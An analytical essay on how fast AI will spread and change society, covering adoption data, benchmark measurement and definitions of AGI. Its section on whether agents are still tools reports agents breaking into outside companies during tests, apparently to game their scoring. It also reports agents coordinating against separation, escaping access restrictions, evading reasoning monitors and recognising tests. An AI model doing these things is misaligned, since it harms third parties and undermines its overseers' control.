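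A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings of several floors. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, owners who bought an electric motor usually put it where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little money. For example, if power makes up 4% of a factory's costs, a motor that halves the power bill cuts total costs by only 2%.

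The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, instead of packing them around the shafts. They could also build single-story factories with lighter walls and roofs, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Workers had more autonomy in the new factories, so firms also had to change whom they hired and how they trained them.

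Most factory owners had good reason to wait before switching to electric motors, since scrapping a sound building rarely paid. Growing industries switched first because they were building new factories anyway. Productivity in American manufacturing surged only in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's first power stations, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors.

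However, part of the 40-year delay came from the technology itself rather than from habits or buildings, because electricity was expensive until large power companies replaced small local generators. AI reaches its users through computers and networks they already have, and its price has fallen much faster than electricity's did. Electrification makes a long delay plausible, but AI could go through the same stages in much less time.

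### The fastest adopters

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts. He thinks the most aggressive users determine how quickly society changes. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok, which is built into X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its owner briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

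Alexander considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important users of AI. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI. He argues that if they developed superintelligence, they could use it to remove other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

Whether the fastest or the typical user matters more depends on the outcome. National productivity is an average, so a few enthusiastic firms can barely move it, but an arms race or a speed-up in AI research may need only one or two organisations. Anthropic's pace of progress appears to have doubled while most American firms were not using AI. This supports Alexander on research and doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy.

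A related objection is that general AI could do much of the work of adapting workplaces to it. Alexander notes that a lawyer can consult a chatbot much as she would consult a paralegal, without new equipment or a training course. A capable agent could also read a company's documents, connect its old databases, rewrite its procedures and teach its staff, whereas the electric motors of 1900 could not help owners redesign their factories.

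This objection is strongest where the delay comes from technical work. In programming, for example, agents can already use the same tools as the staff. The objection is weaker where people disagree about what should change. An agent can draft a new procedure for approving loans, but managers still have to decide who answers for a bad loan, and regulators have to accept the decision. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also in its employees' heads, and those who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to share it.

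New firms could avoid some of these problems by starting without old procedures, as the builders of new factories did, but they would still need customers, licences and suppliers. For now, AI companies use people to help with integration. OpenAI, for instance, has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers. If agents take over this work, AI companies should need fewer engineers for each customer, and new models should come into routine use sooner.

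### Having access and reorganising work

Most adoption figures count anyone who uses AI, however rarely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. Because usage was so low, the estimated gain in labour productivity was only 0.125% to 0.875%. That estimate implies that an hour of work with the tools was worth about a quarter more than an hour without them.

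ChatGPT shows the same gap on a larger scale. It gained 100 million users in its first two months, which Narayanan and Kapoor played down in their guide by pointing out that it had only about 200 million a year later. But by the time the guide appeared, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, and in October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million, a number few technologies have reached so quickly.

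Most people who used ChatGPT used it lightly. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or 26 each on average. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, so the average user sent around seven work messages a week. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day.

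Surveys of doctors show how much estimates of AI use depend on the question asked. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used some form of AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. A doctor who looks up a drug interaction and one who lets a program choose the treatment can both count as using AI for a clinical decision.

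The US Census Bureau has the best regular data on how many firms use AI. An older survey question asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and the share of American firms reporting such use rose from under 4% in late 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. The current question is broader, and the share of firms using AI by that measure rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to the summer of 2026. Part of the jump between the two series comes from the new wording.

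A rise from 18% to 22% increases the ratio of users to non-users by 28%, from 0.22 to 0.28. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve on which this ratio grows at a steady rate. If AI follows such a curve, half of American firms will use it in about three and a half years and 90% in about nine. That would be faster than electric motors spread, though a firm counts as a user even if its only AI is a chatbot that drafts letters.

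McKinsey's survey of August 2026 comes closer to measuring reorganisation. Among companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. This resembles early electrification, when factory owners who attached an electric motor to the old shafts adopted the new technology but gained little from it.

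The flat profits could have other explanations. Companies that started using agents this year may not benefit until later, and competition may force them to pass the gains on to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that in some fields, such as law, AI may only intensify competition between opponents. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage, and clients still have to pay someone to read them. The survey also relies on what companies say about themselves, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

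The clearest support for the normal-technology view is that AI's capabilities have grown faster than its use. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve without instructions, rose from 0.5% to 62.7% on the test's standard set-up between March and September 2026. Over a similar period, AI use by American firms rose by about four percentage points.

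These figures count against people who predicted that language models would displace most office workers within two or three years, but not against *AI 2027*. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will spread fairly gradually until strong AI exists, so both sides expected slow adoption in 2026.

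### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe people are already close to the limit of what is possible in both areas.

In forecasting, that limit comes from chance. Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose every event on a list has an 80% chance of happening. The best possible forecaster says 80% each time and scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 on average. Even a more intelligent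 forecaster couldn't improve on this without new information about the events.

Nobody knows how close the best human forecasters are to that limit. Alexander points out that people could have said in 1980 that political pundits were close to it, before the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did much better. Teams, weighted averages and modelling software have since improved on individual superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never considered the limit fixed, since better polls and training improve forecasts too. They deny only that forecasting is like chess, where huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage.

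AI has come close to the best human forecasters. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a tournament on forecasting current events, a system built by the British company Mantic finished eighth. On ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which lower scores are better, superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025 and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

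If AI only matched human forecasters, that would not refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor said AI would not "meaningfully outperform" people. ForecastBench also includes many questions about prices and other statistics, where a computer has more of an advantage than on wars and elections. A decisive test would need several years of geopolitical questions, teams of experts with simple software, and agreement beforehand on how large a lead is meaningful. If the experts could also use the latest AI, they could copy its answers and would rarely lose by much.

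The evidence on persuasion looks worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

But giving to charity is not clearly against anyone's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection in 2025 to an experiment in which people could donate a £20 bonus, because people often donate voluntarily. Persuading someone to hand over their savings or leak an employer's secrets is harder, and researchers cannot ethically test it on unsuspecting people. Records of fraud might eventually provide better evidence, if investigators can tell which victims were talking to a machine.

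AI could do many kinds of harm without being more persuasive than the best human persuaders. A fraudster who holds 20 conversations a day and succeeds in 2% of them finds two victims a week. Software that is half as persuasive but holds a million conversations a day finds 10,000 victims a day.

### Markets, bureaucracies and AI

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss institutions as a brake on AI. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are more interested in how AI changes institutions. In May 2026 they argued that AI is a "social technology", a means of organising relations among people, and compared it with markets and bureaucracies.

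Markets and bureaucracies let millions of strangers coordinate by leaving out most of the detail about their lives. A price reduces everything that affects the supply of copper to one number, which a builder can use without knowing anything about mining. A census form reduces a household to a few ticked boxes. A language model is also a summary, built from the patterns in an enormous collection of text. People who ask it for advice are drawing on the work of thousands of strangers.

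Every summary leaves out some information, and this affects some people more than others. Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to summarize applicants' letters for its staff. The model will probably handle common situations well, because developers train it to perform well on average. But it may leave out the one detail that would have qualified an applicant with an unusual family arrangement, and nothing would alert the official to the omission. A paper form may also have no space for that detail, but the applicant can see this when she fills it in.

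Farrell and Shalizi think the real "singularity" is the Industrial Revolution, which began two centuries ago and is still under way. On this view, AI could change who holds power inside governments and companies long before it affects productivity figures. Farrell's newsletter article *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes the dispute between *AI 2027* and the normal-technology essay, two works that the columnist Ezra Klein had used to represent different visions of the coming years.

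The comparison with bureaucracies helps identify what to study, but it doesn't indicate how quickly society will change, and Farrell and Shalizi consider the consequences impossible to predict. It also does little to rule out a takeoff. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as early forms of self-motivated agents, but a system can do research or attack a computer network without motives of its own.

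### Attackers need not wait

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts most of the economic argument. He notes that more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose work once seemed easy to automate. He is much more worried about AI's dangers, observing that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets or viruses.

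Narayanan and Kapoor answered Thompson in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). By their account, he thinks that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing dangerous products. They concede that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal with a new model doesn't need to retrain staff or get a regulator's approval. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on a separate claim, that defenders can benefit from AI at least as much as attackers do.

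Narayanan and Kapoor base this claim mainly on the history of computer security. Automated tools have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download many of these tools. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

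Their own theory gives a further reason for concern, because if organisations take years to adopt new technology, hospitals will take years to adopt AI for defence, while attackers can use it at once. Slow adoption protects a hospital clerk's job, but it may also leave the hospital's computers exposed. A large software company can probably fix flaws in its software quickly, but the hospital still has to install the fixes, often on old machines that it cannot easily switch off.

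### Resilience or restraint

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They recommend using AI to find security flaws in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and small businesses, and paying outsiders to report flaws. They also suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. These measures would help even against attackers who don't use AI.

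They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing models. Nuclear nonproliferation was possible because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Strict enforcement would require increasing control over research. It could also leave many organisations relying on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them.

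People who expect a takeoff are more willing to restrict the most advanced systems. Resilience may not help much against a superintelligence that can find a way around every defence, so the AI Futures Project wants governments to delay its development. The comparison with uranium is also less convincing for the most capable models, because training them takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. A government might be able to monitor the few companies with these resources, even if it could not stop older capabilities from spreading.

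The two policies conflict most over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Publishing them gives defenders better tools and weakens monopolies, but nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this conflict and would cautiously encourage open models for now, but be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

This dispute reflects a disagreement about how to act under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. They do not want governments to restrict people's freedom based on such estimates. Alexander replies that being very unsure whether something is safe does not justify acting as if it were. He points out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear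 war, and that in early 2020 many people dismissed the danger of a pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions.

Governments have to decide whether to restrict AI despite uncertainty about its effects, since doing nothing also carries risks. But uncertainty alone does not favour restrictions, which can do harm too. The choice is easier when a delay is short and defenders have a plan for using it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and a few months' warning helps a hospital much more if it has the money and staff to act on it.

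Despite these differences, the joint statement of 2025 lists many policies that both groups support. They think companies should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test advanced models, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They want governments to hire more technical experts. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but they would not let current systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or important government decisions.

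Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor agree more about the near future than their reputations suggest. They all thought strong AI would probably not arrive before 2029, and none of them would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. But Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if strong AI were developed and deployed within a decade, the result would not be normal at all.

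Both groups considered rapid progress in secret especially dangerous because outsiders couldn't check a company's safeguards or prepare for what it was building. They therefore wanted companies to promptly publish their latest capabilities, safety incidents and test results. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had not yet seen concrete action from the US federal government on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety research, even though people on both sides of the argument supported all three.

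## Are the AI systems of 2026 weak or strong?

The agents of 2026 fall between weak and strong AI. It is hard to measure how far they are from either, partly because they change quickly. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 major models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three versions of Google's Gemini 4 between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Many of the most detailed results are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

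These models are much better at some things than others. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Ability varies even between technical subjects. Jaeho Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record for mathematics on Epoch AI's scale but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Anyone measuring generality has to decide how much credit to give such an uneven system.

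### Two ways to score generality

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a framework called Levels of AGI, which classifies systems by how general they are and how well they perform. The lowest level is "no AI", followed by "emerging", which is roughly the ability of an unskilled person. A "competent" system does at least as well as 50% of skilled adults, an "expert" one as well as 90%, and a "virtuoso" as well as 99%, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as narrow virtuosos and general virtuosos as not yet built.

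A general system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A system that is superhuman at 40 out of 100 tasks, competent at 20 and emerging at 40 is rated competent overall, because it is competent or better at 60. It would get the same rating if it were only competent at the first 40. The rating also depends on the choice of tasks, and the framework has no fixed list. A later Google paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), addresses this gap by listing the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

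*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems as a percentage instead. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
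| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The 10-point limit stops a system from making up for a poor memory with superhuman mathematics. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the large advances in that subject since then would add nothing to the total. But a system with full marks in everything except storing memories would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, even though as an employee it would forget each day's work overnight.

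*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a stricter method that penalises uneven abilities. One way to do this is with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 would score zero, which seems too harsh for a system that millions of people find useful. The same model can therefore score more than halfway to AGI or zero, depending on which average is used.

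### How long a task can AI finish?

METR measures generality within one field, mostly software, by the length of the tasks a model can finish, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR times people on a set of tasks, has the model try the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

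The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The first four estimates below are from Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The figure for Mythos Preview is from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
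|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Roughly 16 hours, at the limit of the test |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on a new set of tasks |

By early 2026 the test was almost too easy to measure the models. METR can measure a model accurately only if the model fails a good number of tasks, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). With 31 tasks, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, before allowing for errors in the timings. Many of the long tasks had only an estimated human time because nobody had completed them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for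 Claude Opus 4.6.

Errors in the timings bias the results as well as adding noise. A model gets too much credit for completing a two-hour task that METR lists as taking ten hours, and it seems to fail at something easy when it fails a ten-hour task listed as taking two. Such errors make the fitted curve too flat. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them might reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as large as 60% or no reduction at all.

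METR published a new version in November with longer and more open-ended tasks, but the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), indicates that the problem remains. The estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from a report in The Information. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites that report along with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Going from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September would mean doubling every four months, so the figure is plausible, although the two sets of tasks differ.

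### Unfamiliar games and hard mathematics

A model might do well on software tasks because it was trained on so much code. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether it can also learn something new, using unfamiliar games whose rules and goals players must discover by trying things out. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so players get more credit for using fewer moves.

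In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, the software surrounding the model, and 99.9% with a different one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. With this second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none".

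Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its launch coverage made this mistake. In July OpenAI had already reported that changing the harness tripled its scores, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

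The higher score is arguably more realistic, since a person playing a game also remembers what she was thinking a move ago. In the harness that produced that score, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness too, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

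Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, have risen just as steeply. When its hardest section, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The two figures come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems and released a corrected version in June 2026. Epoch AI measured 97.6% on the 43 corrected Tier 4 problems and declared the section saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

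Both results are evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what they have read. But both are limited to tasks where a computer can immediately check whether a game is won or an answer is correct.

### Success half the time

A 50% time horizon is a generous measure, because few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their assignments. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Extending METR's S-shaped curve through these two points gives a horizon of about four minutes at 95% and half a minute at 99%. This extrapolation is rough, and errors in the timings probably make the horizons at high reliability look too short. METR thinks its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer.

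How much reliability matters depends on who checks the work. A reader commented under Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate can be excellent for a researcher who discards the failures, but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers. Suppose an agent attempts a task that takes a person three hours, succeeds 46% of the time, and leaves the person to redo the failures. It saves an average of 0.46 × 3, or about 1.4 hours, minus the time spent checking. The agent therefore saves almost an hour if checking takes half an hour, but wastes time if checking takes an hour and a half.

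In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The agents completed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

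Fitting a curve like METR's to these four success rates gives the following horizons. The calculation uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this estimate, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable at short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie far outside the two to eight hours that the data cover. But they are consistent with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that forecasts based on benchmarks are 33 times as high for OpenAI and 41 times as high for Google.

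Part of this gap arises because the task times are based on people who work at different speeds. METR's times are for skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. A three-hour task at OpenAI might therefore take one of METR's testers most of a working week. At 50% success, METR's working week is about 18 times the horizon estimated above, so the difference in speed could explain much of that gap, but it cannot explain a gap of 33 or 41 times. The rest probably reflects how messy real work is, though Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from a different index.

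### Work without an answer key

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several ways METR's original tasks were easier than real ones. A computer could score them all, none involved dealing with other agents, and few carried a severe penalty for mistakes. The November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. The models had to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

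Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and their authors might prefer their own approach. The models were also older than GPT-6 Astra.

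The newest models have not clearly overcome this weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This test is the best single piece of evidence that the systems of November 2026 are not strong AI, because it includes the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index. However, the standard is demanding, and many people who are good at their jobs would also fail to meet it.

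The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). He had criticized METR's graph the year before in *The latest AI scaling graph*, partly because the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. A calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers instantly, while a person needs several minutes. Marcus is right that the graph's results cannot be generalized to other kinds of work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) likewise notes that the graph covers only programming and AI research and does not measure how many jobs AI could displace. Within those fields, though, tasks that take people longer do tend to be harder for models, and the graph relies only on that tendency.

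### When will AGI arrive?

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on which of these weaknesses the definition allows. The forecasting site Metaculus has questions based on two different definitions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a third.

| Forecast | What the AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | Pass as human in a text conversation, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game | August 2028 |
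| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | Pass a longer and tougher conversation test, answer questions in many subjects, write code, and assemble a model car from its instructions | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (spring 2026) | Outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

The two Metaculus questions attract similar numbers of people on the same site, so the four-year gap between them probably comes mostly from their definitions. The model car task alone requires a capable robot, which has little to do with the mathematics and programming in which AI has improved fastest. The institute's date also differs because the institute surveyed different people and because the date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. That implies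 about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date would be even later without this assumption.

The three definitions describe different events, and a company could truthfully announce that it had met the first definition twenty years before anyone met the third. The experts may also be too slow to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the experts substantially underestimate progress.

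### Are these systems still tools?

AI agents could stop being tools without becoming strong AI if people could no longer rely on them to act only where they had permission. Several incidents in 2026 raised this possibility.

On 11–13 July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations since April, during misconfigured tests. It reported a fourth incident in September.

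Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended external hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved, and it later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported. It still released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

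The incidents show that instructions and technical barriers do not reliably keep these agents within bounds. A more capable model may be harder to contain. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. The institute had switched off OpenAI's filters for hacking, so the public version should do this less often. OpenAI nevertheless called Astra its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best follows people's intentions. Both the test result and OpenAI's description could be accurate if Astra behaves better in ordinary use but is also better at getting around obstacles.

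None of this requires superintelligence. The agents broke into computers during tests of that skill, or used it to get past an obstacle, and people eventually found and stopped them. In 1988 a small program with no general abilities, written by a student named Robert Morris, spread to thousands of computers and overwhelmed many of them, although he had not meant it to do such damage. The apparent motive at Hugging Face also resembles a familiar problem with recommendation systems, in which software optimizes for the score it receives instead of what its makers wanted.

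Companies have made some progress since. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reports that, by Anthropic's own measurement, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, tried to get around boundaries about 85% less often than the company's past models. But even a low rate matters when people run millions of agents. If 100,000 agents each had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking out on a given day, about ten would break out every day.

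Supervision may also be getting harder. Safety teams often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but GPT-6 Astra reportedly does some of this reasoning in internal calculations that nobody can read, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is working to keep the reasoning readable. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests, and that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer in testing than it is.

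For most users in 2026, these systems still behave like tools, because they start when someone gives them a task and stop when it is done. Their makers can switch them off, as the pauses showed. But OpenAI did not realise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

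## Could gradual progress end where the takeoff scenario ends?

People could lose control of AI by giving it a little more work and authority every year, even if no system ever breaks out of a test. Several writers argue that this could lead to outcomes that most people associate with a sudden superintelligence. They disagree about how capable the machines would have to become first.

### Two gradual routes to very capable AI

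Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) contrasts hard and soft takeoffs. In a hard takeoff, one computer or group of computers rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own. In a soft takeoff, which Tomasik considers more likely, AI improves in small steps and many parts of society change together. Banks, hospitals and armies would all adopt better systems as they appeared, so no single project would get far ahead.

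Tomasik takes one of his reasons from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. A project that tried to take over the world with self-improving AI would have to outpace an economy of 7 billion people. The project could gain wealth and power much more easily by specialising and selling its services, as companies do.

Tomasik suggests that the length of a takeoff may matter less than who controls its results. A few developers would make the important choices in a hard takeoff, while governments, customers and the public would have years to influence those choices in a soft one. Even in a soft takeoff, he expects machines eventually to think too fast for people to keep up, so people would have to hand over power to AI they trusted or to digital copies of human minds. He thinks a single authority would probably emerge in the long run, partly because a computer, unlike a king, can reprogram its servants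 to obey.

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) describes a different route, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Each service does a limited task, such as translating a document, and then stops. A translation service might use superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would only translate text.

Developing new services also consists of tasks, such as interpreting requests, suggesting designs and testing the results. Drexler reasons that if AI gradually automates human tasks, it will gradually automate these too. Services could then improve quickly and cover nearly everything people do, without any single system rewriting itself or pursuing broad goals of its own.

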